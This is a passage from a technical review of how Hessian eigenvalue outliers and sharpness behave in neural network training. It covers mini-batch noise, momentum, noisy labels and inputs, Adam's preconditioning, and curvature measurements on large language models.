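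The eigenvalues probably shrank in the 2019 experiment because of the loss and the stage of training. The architecture alone is an unlikely reason, since the convolutional network's sharpness rose as the learning rate decayed. Lowering the learning rate removes the cap on sharpness, but sharpness then rises only if α is positive. With cross-entropy, α can turn negative late in training as the network becomes confident. By step 40,000, the ResNet-32 had trained on each CIFAR-10 image about 100 times, and a drop in the learning rate often lets such a network fit its training images much more closely. This source of flattening is much weaker for language models, which typically train on most of their text only once and cannot predict the next word with certainty.

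Ghorbani and colleagues used label smoothing, which limits how much growing confidence can shrink the outliers. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. With their setting and ten classes, the network fits best when it gives the correct class a probability p of 0.91. For each output, the curvature of cross-entropy is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.08 at p = 0.91. Growing confidence could therefore shrink the outliers about threefold in this example, but not make them vanish.

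Two other differences may have contributed. Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate when the sharpness was already at its limit of 2/η, while Ghorbani and colleagues do not report how λ₁ compared with that limit before the drop. With batches of 128, λ₁ may have been well below the limit, and then lowering the rate would have raised a limit that was not constraining it. The standard ResNet-32 also has batch normalisation, so its eigenvalues may have shrunk simply because its weights grew. Comparing the eigenvalues before and after the drop would require the size of the weights at both points, which Ghorbani and colleagues do not give.

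## Do outliers grow or shrink when training is noisier?

The answer depends on the kind of noise and on which Hessian one measures. At the same weights, the Hessian of a small batch has larger outliers than the Hessian of the full training set. But training with small batches tends to reach weights where the full Hessian has smaller outliers. Noise in the labels or inputs changes the loss, and can enlarge or shrink the outliers.

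### Sampling a batch at fixed weights

A mini-batch Hessian equals the full Hessian plus a random fluctuation that averages to zero over batches. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, worked out how this fluctuation moves the outliers. For a batch of B examples drawn from N, they use the effective batch size

b = B/(1 − B/N)

which is close to B for a small batch and grows without limit as the batch approaches the full training set. Let P be the number of weights and σ²/b the typical variance of one entry of the fluctuation matrix, so that σ measures how much the Hessian varies between examples. With

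s² = Pσ²/b

the eigenvalues of the fluctuation matrix alone spread between −2s and 2s. If the full Hessian has an outlier λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the mini-batch Hessian is

λ₁ + s²/λ₁ if λ₁ > s, and 2s otherwise.

Take λ₁ = 10. Halving a small batch doubles s²:

| Batch | s² | Edge of the bulk, 2s | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A small batch | 25 | 10 | 12.5 |
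| Half that size | 50 | 14.1 | 15 |
| A quarter | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| An eighth | 200 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

By the fourth row the largest eigenvalue has doubled, but the edge of the bulk has grown faster and reached it. In the last row, no eigenvalue stands out from the bulk. A noisier batch therefore has a larger λ₁ but less distinct outliers. The outliers also move closer together in relative terms. At s² = 25, an outlier of 20 rises to 21.25 and one of 10 rises to 12.5, so their ratio falls from 2 to 1.7.

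The batch's top eigenvalue rises because its eigenvector fits some of the batch's random variation. Each nearly flat direction contributes about σ²/(bλ₁), and P of them add up to s²/λ₁. The same effect makes the most negative eigenvalue more negative.

The theorem assumes that the full Hessian has only a few non-zero eigenvalues, that the entries of the fluctuation matrix are only weakly dependent and have similar variances, and that the numbers of weights and examples go to infinity together. Weak dependence is the most doubtful assumption, because in a network with 15.3 million weights, a batch of 128 images determines all 234 trillion entries.

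Granziol and colleagues tested the theorem on a VGG-16 of that size, trained on CIFAR-100 without batch normalisation. At successive points in training, they averaged the largest eigenvalue over ten batches of 128 and compared it with a prediction from the full λ₁ and a separate estimate of σ. The prediction was within one standard deviation of the measured value. This is a loose test, because the eigenvalue varied a lot between batches and the prediction could be off by about 30% at this batch size. A version of the theorem for the Gauss–Newton matrix fitted better, as expected if the outliers come from that matrix. The gap between the mini-batch and full λ₁ widened sharply once the learning rate began to fall, because the Hessian then varied more from example to example.

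### Learning rates and batch size

To second order, a gradient step lowers the loss on its own batch if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of that batch's Hessian. From this, Granziol and colleagues derived a rule for the highest usable learning rate in SGD. They argued that it is proportional to the batch size for small batches, where the term s²/λ₁ dominates, and that it stops rising with batch size for large batches, where λ₁ dominates.

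The small-batch half of this argument goes beyond their theorem. The formula λ₁ + s²/λ₁ holds only while λ₁ exceeds s, so s²/λ₁ never exceeds λ₁. In the example, cutting the batch to a quarter lowers the limit on η from 0.16 to 0.10, whereas a limit proportional to batch size would fall to 0.04. For even smaller batches, the largest eigenvalue is 2s, and the limit is proportional to the square root of the batch size.

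The experiments support the proportional rule better than the theorem does. With batches of 128, the highest learning rate at which the VGG-16 trained was 0.01. When Granziol and colleagues scaled the rate in proportion to the batch size, accuracy stayed level up to batches of 512, dropped slightly at 1,024 and further at 2,048, and the network did not train at 4,096. A square-root rule reduces the rate less for small batches (to 0.005 instead of 0.0025 for a batch of 32), and training under it went badly or diverged. For Adam, the square-root rule worked down to batches of 16, while doubling the rate along with the batch size made training diverge.

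Doubling the VGG-16's learning rate to 0.02 lowered the loss faster at first, but training later diverged. This fits the finding that the Hessian varies more between examples as training goes on. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of why the proportional rule also fails at large learning rates and very small batches.

### Why small batches lead to flatter weights

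Noise also affects where the weights end up. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) reports that training with large batches ends at points where the loss is more sensitive to small changes in the weights. The paper measures sensitivity by the largest rise in the loss within a small region, not by a Hessian eigenvalue.

Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, gave an early explanation in terms of eigenvalues. They described the loss near its minimum as a valley with a flat floor:

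L = L* + ½ Σᵢ λᵢ(v) uᵢ²

The coordinates uᵢ run across the valley and v runs along it, and the curvatures λᵢ depend on v. Batch noise keeps each uᵢ away from zero, which pushes v towards places where the valley walls are less steep. This is the same force as in self-stabilisation, except that noise, rather than instability, makes the uᵢ swing.

Wei and Schwab assumed that the covariance of the gradient noise is the Hessian divided by b. The average uᵢ² then settles near η/(2b) in every steep direction, and the trace T of the Hessian falls on average by

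(η²/4b) ‖∇T‖²

at each step. For the loss ½c²x², with x running across the valley and c along it, the trace on the valley floor is c² and the formula gives a fall of η²/b of its current value per step. With η = 0.1 and b = 100, the curvature halves in about 6,900 steps. With b = 10 it halves in about 690, and with the full batch it does not fall at all.

Wei and Schwab tested whether such valleys exist by training a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with SGD. From thousands of points along each run, they used gradient descent without noise to reach the valley floor, then measured the loss along straight lines between neighbouring floor points. This loss stayed close to zero after the first few epochs, as a connected valley would require.

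Their theorem is about the trace, which can fall even while λ₁ rises. The result also depends on the shape of the noise. They showed that noise of equal strength in all steep directions lowers the product of the non-zero eigenvalues instead of their sum. If the eigenvalues are 1000 and 1, halving either one halves the product, so this kind of noise does not favour shrinking the outliers over the smaller eigenvalues.

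### Batch sharpness and the edge of stochastic stability

Wei and Schwab's argument applies once the weights have reached the valley. Earlier in training, progressive sharpening raises λ₁, and full-batch gradient descent stops this rise at about 2/η. With small batches, λ₁ stops rising at a lower level. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity reaches 2/η in that case. They call it batch sharpness:

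E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one random batch, and E is the average over batches. The step −ηg changes the loss on that batch by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀH_B g. The two terms cancel on average when batch sharpness is 2/η. Above that value, steps on average raise the loss on the batch used to compute them.

A loss with two weights, x and y, shows how batch sharpness can exceed λ₁. Suppose half the batches have loss 50x² and the other half have loss 50y². Both eigenvalues of the full Hessian are 50, but every batch has a curvature of 100 along its own gradient, so batch sharpness is 100. At η = 0.02, full-batch gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, while SGD multiplies either x or y by −1 at each step and makes no progress. At η = 0.021, the factor is −1.1 and SGD diverges, although λ₁ is about half of 2/η.

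Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size. The full λ₁ levelled off below that, at lower values for smaller batches. Above a critical batch size, λ₁ approached the value it reaches in full-batch training. They also proved that, on a quadratic loss, SGD is unstable if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin, even when λ₁ does not.

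SGD oscillates even in flat regions because gradients differ between batches, so oscillation alone does not show that curvature limits training. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore tested what happens when the learning rate or batch size changes mid-run. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled again near the current value of 2/η and λ₁ settled lower. The same changes earlier in training caused no such spike. Shrinking the batch does not immediately change the full loss or λ₁, so λ₁ cannot be what determines whether training is stable.

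Enlarging the batch or lowering the learning rate let λ₁ rise again, but it ended lower than if the whole run had used the lower rate. The final λ₁ therefore depends on the run's history as well as its current settings.

They also compared SGD using batches of 16 with three noisy versions of full-batch gradient descent. Like SGD, randomly reweighting the examples kept λ₁ well below 2/η; it changes the Hessian at each step much as sampling does. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not keep λ₁ well below 2/η, whether the noise was equally strong in every direction or matched the variance of SGD's noise for each weight. Zhu and colleagues also found that with small batches, the final sharpness was well below 2/η and varied little between runs, whereas with noise added to the gradient it fluctuated below the limit.

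### How far below the limit does sharpness settle?

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the gap by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations of the previous section. As before, x is the distance the weights have moved along the top eigenvector, and y is the sharpness minus 2/η:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

The new term ζ is the random error of the batch gradient along the top eigenvector, with mean zero and variance σ² (a different σ from the one in the mini-batch theorem). For y to stay level on average, the average of x² must be 2α/β. For x² to stay level as well, the noise it gains at each step must balance what it loses by shrinking:

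(1 + ηy)² × 2α/β + η²σ² = 2α/β

When ηy is small, this gives y ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α). The sharpness therefore settles below 2/η by

ηβσ²/(4α)

As before, α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness, except that the gradient's component along the top eigenvector is now removed first.

Offsetting progressive sharpening takes swings of a certain size. Without noise, only instability can produce them, so the sharpness has to reach 2/η. Batch noise supplies some of the swings, so the sharpness can level off at a lower value. If α falls to zero, the formula gives an infinite gap. No progressive sharpening then opposes the noise, and the sharpness keeps drifting down, as in Wei and Schwab's valley.

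Liao and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. A fully connected network with tanh units settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The drop was much larger in a convolutional network, from about 202 with the full batch to 131 with batches of 50.

Since σ² is roughly proportional to 1/b, the gap should be too. In the tanh network, the gap fell slightly faster, as b^−1.27. The measured σ² fell as b^−1.21, so most of the deviation from 1/b comes from the noise. This test covers only how the gap changes with batch size, because Liao and colleagues rescaled the predictions to match the measured gap at a batch size of 50. They did this because the absolute prediction is sensitive to errors in α. The derivation also treats α and β as constants and assumes that only one eigenvalue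 is near the limit.

Andreyev and Beneventano had found no power law of this kind in any of their settings. Part of the conflict may come from how each group defined the gap. Liao and colleagues measured it from the full-batch sharpness of 207.8, while Andreyev and Beneventano measured it from 2/η. Measured from 2/η, the tanh network's gap at batch size 1,000 would be −7.4, which no power law can fit. Andreyev and Beneventano also argue that no simple law should hold, because the final λ₁ depends on the training path.

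The two groups also disagree about the mechanism. In the formula, gradient noise is enough to lower the sharpness, but in Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, Gaussian gradient noise was not. They conclude that injected noise fails to lower the sharpness even when its covariance matches SGD's. However, the Gaussian noises they describe are independent across weights. SGD's noise is strongest along outlier directions, which combine many weights, so the artificial noise may have had a far smaller σ² there.

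*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* gives some support to the gradient-noise account. It derives a correction from the noise in all top k Hessian directions, not just the first. Adding this correction to full-batch gradient descent brought its sharpness closer to that of SGD. This result fits the earlier finding that updates in the dominant subspace hardly reduce the loss but keep the curvature down.

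### Momentum reverses its effect in small batches

With full-batch gradient descent, momentum m raises the stability limit from 2/η to 2(1 + m)/η. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that it does the opposite in small batches, where batch sharpness settled near

2(1 − m)/η

With learning rate η = 0.004 and momentum m = 0.9, the full-batch limit is 950 and the small-batch level is 50. Without momentum, both would be 500. The full λ₁ falls with batch sharpness, so momentum with small batches leads to flatter weights than plain SGD does at the same learning rate.

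In full-batch training at the edge of stability, the gradient along the top eigenvector changes sign at every step, so momentum partly cancels these alternating gradients. In small-batch training, instability builds up slowly over many random steps, so momentum with coefficient m has the effect of raising the learning rate from η to η/(1 − m).

For a single weight, Andreyev and colleagues derived a formula that covers both cases. If the curvature has mean a and varies between batches with variance V, the highest stable learning rate satisfies

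1/η = a/(2(1 + m)) + V/(2a(1 − m))

Suppose the mean curvature a is 100. Without batch noise, momentum of 0.9 raises the highest stable learning rate from 0.02 to 0.038. If batch noise gives the curvature a standard deviation of 100 (V = 10,000), the same momentum lowers the highest stable rate from 0.01 to about 0.0019.

In experiments on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batches of up to about 16 counted as small. Batch sharpness rose gradually with batch size between the two regimes, and much practical CIFAR-10 training falls in this range. At a batch size of 16, raising the momentum from 0.9 to 0.95 partway through a run made the loss spike, as expected if the limit had halved.

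Plain SGD at η = 0.01 and SGD with momentum of 0.9 at η = 0.001 reached about the same λ₁ with batches of 4, though their weights followed different paths. Andreyev and colleagues have not proved that batch sharpness determines stability with momentum, and they tested only image classifiers up to the size of a ResNet-18.

### Noisy labels

Wrong labels affect the outliers mainly through the weights the network learns. The outliers come from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which, with squared error or cross-entropy, depends on the network's outputs and their gradients but not on the labels.

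Label noise can enlarge the outliers by making the network less confident. In a two-class problem where 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a network that learns the true frequencies gives the more common label a probability p of 0.8, so the factor p(1 − p) in the curvature is 0.16. With clean labels, p might be 0.99, which makes the factor about 0.01. If the output gradients were the same in both cases, the outliers would be about 16 times larger with the noisy labels. This difference disappears if the network memorises the wrong labels, because it then becomes confident in them.

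Fewer studies measure the outliers directly. Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100% wrong labels, and others on images with added Gaussian noise. They compared λ₁ with nine other measures as predictors of the gap between training and test performance. This comparison does not show how noise changes the outliers.

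SGD itself also responds to label noise. In their small models, Zhu and colleagues found that fresh random errors in the labels led to the flattest minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show that this depends on the noise being equally strong in every output. They studied deep linear networks trained with squared error on the outputs of a linear map plus random errors. At small learning rates, SGD approximately minimises

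L(w) + (η/4) E‖g‖²

where g is again the batch gradient. Among weights that fit the data equally well, SGD therefore favours those with the smallest batch gradients. A noisy output contributes more to these gradients than a quiet one, whereas the trace of the Hessian counts all outputs equally. Small gradients and low curvature therefore coincide only when the noise is the same in every output.

Suppose a two-layer network copies two inputs to two outputs. Hidden unit i receives input i with weight qᵢ and passes it to output i with weight pᵢ, so a perfect fit needs pᵢqᵢ = 1. If the inputs have variance 1 and the labels for both outputs are equally noisy, SGD settles at pᵢ = qᵢ = 1, and all four non-zero Hessian eigenvalues are 2. Suppose instead that the label noise for output 2 has ten times the standard deviation of the noise for output 1. The errors of output 2 also reach the gradient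 through hidden unit 1, multiplied by that unit's signal. SGD reduces this gradient noise by shrinking q₁, and p₁ has to grow to keep p₁q₁ = 1. SGD therefore moves away from the flatter solution to one that fits equally well, with p₁² ≈ 7.1, p₂² ≈ 0.71 and eigenvalues of about 8.5, 7.2, 2.1 and 0.85.

In this example, uneven noise raises λ₁ about fourfold and the trace from 8 to 18.7. Xu and colleagues proved that the trace can become arbitrarily large as the noise becomes more uneven. They proved a similar result for λ₁ only when the noise and the input variances align with the target map.

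In experiments with fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, the trace also rose as the label noise became more uneven, both in regression and in classification. Switching a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, so it came from batch noise and not from the shape of the loss alone. The paper suggests that language models may sharpen because of uneven noise, since common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but it does not test this on a full-size language model.

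This is consistent with Wei and Schwab, who assumed gradient noise proportional to the Hessian, because uneven label noise breaks that assumption. It is also consistent with the experiments in which smaller batches lowered λ₁, because the theory covers small learning rates, at which λ₁ can stay well below any stability limit. At larger rates, the limit on batch sharpness may stop the rise, but Xu and colleagues leave that case open.

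### Noisy inputs

Input noise changes the Gauss–Newton matrix directly, unlike label noise. For logistic regression with two classes, the Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the examples. If the weights are fixed and p changes little, random noise of variance v in each input coordinate raises every eigenvalue by about v times the average of p(1 − p). If this adds 0.1 to both an outlier of 10 and a bulk eigenvalue of 0.01, the outlier grows by 1%, but its ratio to the bulk eigenvalue falls from 1,000 to about 92.

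Adversarial training replaces random noise with small input changes chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, trained a classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. The three largest Hessian eigenvalues rose almost in proportion to the size of the adversarial changes. Plots of the loss around the trained weights showed far less sharpening with random noise of the same size.

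Yamada and colleagues' proof is less convincing than their measurements because it assumes that one set of weights minimises the loss on every example separately. This would require all the inputs, after flipping the sign for one class, to point in the same direction as the weights. In that case, all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal and there are no outliers. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographed house numbers), they plotted the loss in random directions and found that the plots became steeper as the adversarial changes grew, but they did not measure eigenvalues.

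### The evidence by type of noise

| Noise | Hessian measured | Direction of change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller batch, fixed weights | Mini-batch | λ₁ rises, but outliers stand out less | Strong for the rise in λ₁; moderate for its size, which Granziol and colleagues checked within wide margins |
| Smaller batches during training | Full | λ₁ falls | Strong for small image classifiers, where Andreyev and Beneventano and Liao and colleagues agree on the direction |
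| Momentum with small batches | Full | λ₁ falls further | Moderate: consistent experiments by Andreyev and colleagues, but only a partial theory |
| Gaussian noise added to full-batch gradients | Full | Little change, or a fall | Weak: experiments and theory disagree |
| Equal label noise in every output | Full | The trace reaches its minimum | Strong for linear networks at small learning rates; weak elsewhere |
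| Uneven label noise | Full | The trace rises, and so does λ₁ in a special case | Moderate: a proof for linear networks and trace measurements in others by Xu and colleagues |
| Random input noise | Full | A small rise, relatively larger in the bulk | Weak: logistic regression only |
| Adversarial input changes | Full | λ₁ rises | Moderate for logistic regression; weak for deep networks, where Yamada and colleagues only plotted the loss |

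## Do outliers matter for adaptive optimisers and large language models?

Outliers affect Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, only if they remain after it rescales each weight's step. In language models, this rescaling removes or shrinks many outliers, but it leaves others and can create new ones. The remaining outliers still help determine the highest stable learning rate. Little research has tested whether they also slow language model training.

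### Adam and the preconditioned Hessian

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

It then updates the weight by

w ← w − ηm/(√s + δ)

where the tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, though developers of language models often lower β₂ to 0.95. Because of the division, a weight whose gradients are typically around 100 takes steps of about the same size as a weight whose gradients are around 0.01.

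To see when this is stable, suppose the divisors √s + δ stay fixed for a while, and let D be the diagonal matrix that contains them. Without momentum, each update is −ηD⁻¹∇L. In terms of the rescaled weights z = D^½w, this is an ordinary gradient descent step with learning rate η. The Hessian of the loss with respect to z is

D^−½ H D^−½

The largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, called the preconditioned sharpness, determines Adam's stability as λ₁ determines the stability of gradient descent.

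Momentum changes the limit. Along an eigenvector with preconditioned curvature λ, the error x follows

next x = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)λ) × x − β₁ × previous x

At the limit, x flips sign at each step and keeps its size. Setting both the next and the previous error to −x gives

λ = 2(1 + β₁) / (η(1 − β₁))

which is 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. The corresponding limit for gradient descent with momentum was 3.8/η. Adam's is ten times higher because it multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁ = 0.1.

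In 2022, Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness rises to about 38/η and hovers there. One reason is that Adam's divisors, √s, adapt to the gradients. For a single weight with loss ½λx², the gradient is λx, so √s settles near λ|x| and the preconditioned curvature is about λ/(λ|x|) = 1/|x|, whatever the value of λ. As x approaches the minimum, this curvature climbs past 38/η and the weight starts to oscillate more widely. The larger gradients then raise s, which lowers the curvature again. The weight ends up oscillating at a distance of about η/38 from the minimum. Gradient descent would diverge on the same loss if λ were above 2/η.

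Most language models use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Kalra and colleagues derived the limit for this version:

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of the shrinkage, known as weight decay. With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the limit falls only from 38,000 to about 37,998.

The averaging periods may also affect how sharp a region Adam reaches. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) predict that raising β₂ with β₁ fixed pushes Adam towards sharper regions when batches are large, and can do the opposite when batches are small. They use the size of the gradients as a stand-in for sharpness, so the theory does not cover individual outliers.

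### When does rescaling remove an outlier?

Adam rescales weights one at a time, so its effect on an outlier depends on the outlier's direction. Take the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

whose steep direction lies exactly along the x axis. If x and y are about equally far from the minimum, their full-batch gradients differ by a factor of 1000. Adam divides each curvature by the size of the corresponding gradient, so the two preconditioned curvatures are equal and the outlier vanishes.

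With small batches, noise dominates the squared gradients. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the curvature, as Wei and Schwab assumed, then √s is only √1000 ≈ 32 times larger for x than for y. Dividing by √s reduces the ratio of the curvatures from 1000 to about 32.

Now turn the valley by 45 degrees, so that the steep direction is x + y and the flat one is x − y. The Hessian becomes

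H = [500.5 499.5; 499.5 500.5]

Its eigenvalues are still 1000 and 1, but the gradients of x and y now have the same typical size. Adam divides both gradients by the same number, which leaves the ratio of the eigenvalues unchanged.

| Steep direction | Raw ratio | Ratio with large-batch Adam | Ratio with small-batch Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the x axis | 1000 | 1 | About 32 |
| Diagonal | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

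The two losses have identical raw spectra, so neither λ₁ nor the outlier ratio ζ is enough to predict how well Adam will do.

### One outlier per token?

Meterez and colleagues saw both effects of batch size in a language model. They trained a transformer with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and measured the raw and preconditioned spectra at three points in training.

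Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class for each token in the vocabulary, which had 8,192 tokens in this experiment. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum split into two parts at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors above the split lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. This is the closest known counterpart to the rule of one outlier per class, but the match is rough because eigenvalues decline gradually within each part of the spectrum. The experiment also used only one vocabulary size. Training the same model with vocabularies of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens would show whether the split moves with vocabulary size.

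With batches of 1,024, this group of outliers disappeared from the preconditioned spectrum. Meterez and colleagues argue that large-batch Adam can cancel the unembedding layer's curvature because that curvature is closely aligned with the coordinate axes, while small-batch Adam only takes its square root.

Large-batch training also had extreme outliers, both positive and negative. Their eigenvectors lay entirely in the layers that expand the internal state inside each transformer block. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the outliers come from units that are almost never active. The weights of such a unit receive almost no gradient, so s shrinks towards zero and Adam divides by a tiny number. For example, dividing a raw curvature of 0.01 by 0.000001 gives a preconditioned curvature of 10,000. Rare tokens cause a similar problem in the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token.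 If a token has not appeared for a long time, its divisor is tiny when it returns, and the loss may spike.

Rescaling had little effect on the rest of the spectrum. Between roughly the 100,000th and the 10-millionth eigenvalue, the raw and preconditioned Gauss–Newton spectra had the same shape at every batch size. The i-th largest eigenvalue was nearly proportional to 1/i, so the eigenvalues fell by a factor of about 80 over this range. Adam therefore removed some of the largest curvatures but did not make the small ones more uniform.

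### How Adam changes the top eigenvector

Adam also changes which raw outliers a network develops. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* tracks the top eigenvectors of small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The direction of the top eigenvector gradually stabilised with SGD, but with Adam it kept turning and, after enough steps, was almost unrelated to its earlier direction.

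The paper also measures how many weights an eigenvector involves by adding up the fourth powers of its entries. For an eigenvector of length 1 with k equal entries and zeros elsewhere, the sum is 1/k. Under Adam, the sum for the top eigenvector rose to about 0.1, the value it would have if the eigenvector involved only ten of the network's roughly 90,000 weights equally. Under SGD, the top eigenvector spread over more and more weights.

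An eigenvector concentrated on a few weights is closer to the coordinate axes, where Adam's rescaling works best. But these measurements are of the raw Hessian, so they do not show whether rescaling removed the outliers. The difference between the optimisers held for most batch sizes and learning rates, but not in full-batch training.

### Spectra of models with 70 and 120 billion weights

Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 Lanczos steps, far too many for today's larger models. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) measured a 70-billion-weight version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a larger model. Software for training such models normally discards information that an exact Hessian-vector product needs. HessFormer avoids this by placing whole layers on different processors, but most of them then sit idle while one works. A single Hessian-vector product took about 24 processor-hours.

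HessFormer does not reorthogonalise the Lanczos vectors because storing them all would take too much memory. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, several ghost eigenvalues appeared within 25 steps. Granziol therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps and mostly used ten steps for the largest model.

On text from Wikipedia, the ten estimated eigenvalues of the 70-billion-weight model ranged from −82,222 to 21,408, and a single value near zero had almost all the spectral weight. The two most negative estimates, −82,222 and −81,375, are so close that one could be a ghost of the other. Their spectral weights offer a rough check, since a random vector gives each eigenvalue of this model an average weight of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Both estimates had weights near that figure, which suggests two real outliers. On news articles, the similar pair was −72,160 and −71,472, but the second had a weight of only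 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so it is more likely to be a ghost.

Large negative outliers are unexpected in a trained model, because the loss curves steeply downward along their eigenvectors. The choice of text may partly explain them. Granziol also measured outliers in Pythia-12B, a language model with public training data. As the sample grew, the negative outliers disappeared on the training data, but they shrank without disappearing on Wikipedia text that Granziol treated as new to the model. Small samples are another possible cause, since sampling noise makes the most negative eigenvalue more negative.

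The outliers depend on real text. When Granziol fed random data to a trained language model, the spectrum had no outliers. In a 1.5-billion-weight model tested on news articles, the number of outliers increased with sample size, whereas in image classifiers it hardly depends on sample size. Granziol did not repeat the measurements with other random vectors or samples, so it is unclear how much these counts vary.

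Granziol and Juarev made the measurement faster by subtracting two ordinary gradients. Each processor shifts only its own share of the weights and computes only its own part of the product Hv, so no processor has to collect the whole model. On a 32-billion-weight model, one product took 22 seconds on eight processors, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer.

The largest model they measured was OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. They used ten Lanczos steps, text sequences of 64 tokens and a step size ε of 0.0001, and again found very large negative eigenvalues. They suggest that the model has not memorised the text, but call the plot "only indicative" because they did not know its training data and lacked the resources to try larger samples. The step size was within the range, 0.0001 to 0.001, that revealed outliers in Pythia-160M and gave a fairly consistent spectrum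 for Pythia-1.4B.

Both studies measured the raw Hessian of finished models. They show that very large models have outliers, but not which of these would remain after Adam's rescaling or affect training.

### Curvature shared between layers

The 94% error from ignoring interactions between layers, mentioned earlier, comes from Granziol and Juarev's test of the common simplifying assumption that the Hessian is block-diagonal. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, and then by the same vector with every entry outside one layer set to zero. If the layers did not interact, the two products would agree within that layer.

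| Model | Average relative error | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion weights, general text | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3 billion weights, code | 1.21 | 0.004 |

For Qwen, the figures imply that only about a tenth of the product's squared length came from the layer itself and the rest from its interactions with other layers.

The result for the coding model is harder to trust. The block-diagonal approximation had a relative error well above 1, so it did worse than replacing the product with zero, which would give an error of exactly 1. Interactions between layers should not produce this consistently. Flipping the sign of the random vector inside one layer reverses that layer's own contribution and leaves the others unchanged, so on average the contributions neither reinforce nor cancel one another. The large error and near-zero cosine look more like noise in the two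 products, perhaps from rounding. The Qwen result is therefore the better evidence against block-diagonal approximations.

### Critical sharpness

Some of the fast attention routines in language models do not support exact Hessian-vector products. Kalra and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the loss. Given the update direction Δ that the optimiser has already computed, let η_c be the smallest learning rate at which the step −ηΔ would increase the loss. The critical sharpness is

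λ_c = 2/η_c

To find η_c, they double or halve a trial learning rate until one value lowers the loss and another raises it, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. Because η_c changes little from one step to the next, this usually takes five or six forward passes.

On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, λ_c is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length along its eigenvector. It cannot exceed λ₁, and equals it when the gradient lies entirely along the top eigenvector. The same relation holds for the preconditioned Hessian and gradient in Adam without momentum, but is only approximate with momentum.

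Critical sharpness therefore depends on the gradient's direction as well as on curvature. If the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1000 and 1, critical sharpness is about 11 when 1% of the gradient's squared length lies along the steep direction, and about 500 when half does. In a small network trained with full batches, Kalra and colleagues saw λ₁ rise steadily, while λ_c stayed almost flat before jumping to the stability limit. With smaller batches, λ₁ and λ_c rose together.

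They also calculated λ_c for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, using checkpoints its developers released from throughout training. λ_c fell quickly at first, then rose for the rest of the 4-trillion-token pre-training and through a further stage of 50 billion tokens. This is the best evidence so far of progressive sharpening at that scale. However, the learning rate was falling throughout the rise, and a falling learning rate can itself let sharpness increase. The data cannot show how much the sharpness would have risen at a constant learning rate, and some of the increase could reflect a change in alignment.

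Kalra and colleagues also used the idea to study forgetting. They took updates computed on a mixture of mathematics and pre-training text and measured how far the model could move along them before its loss on other data rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the pre-training loss than for the other tasks. The measure suggested using about 70% pre-training text. In training runs, about 60% gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

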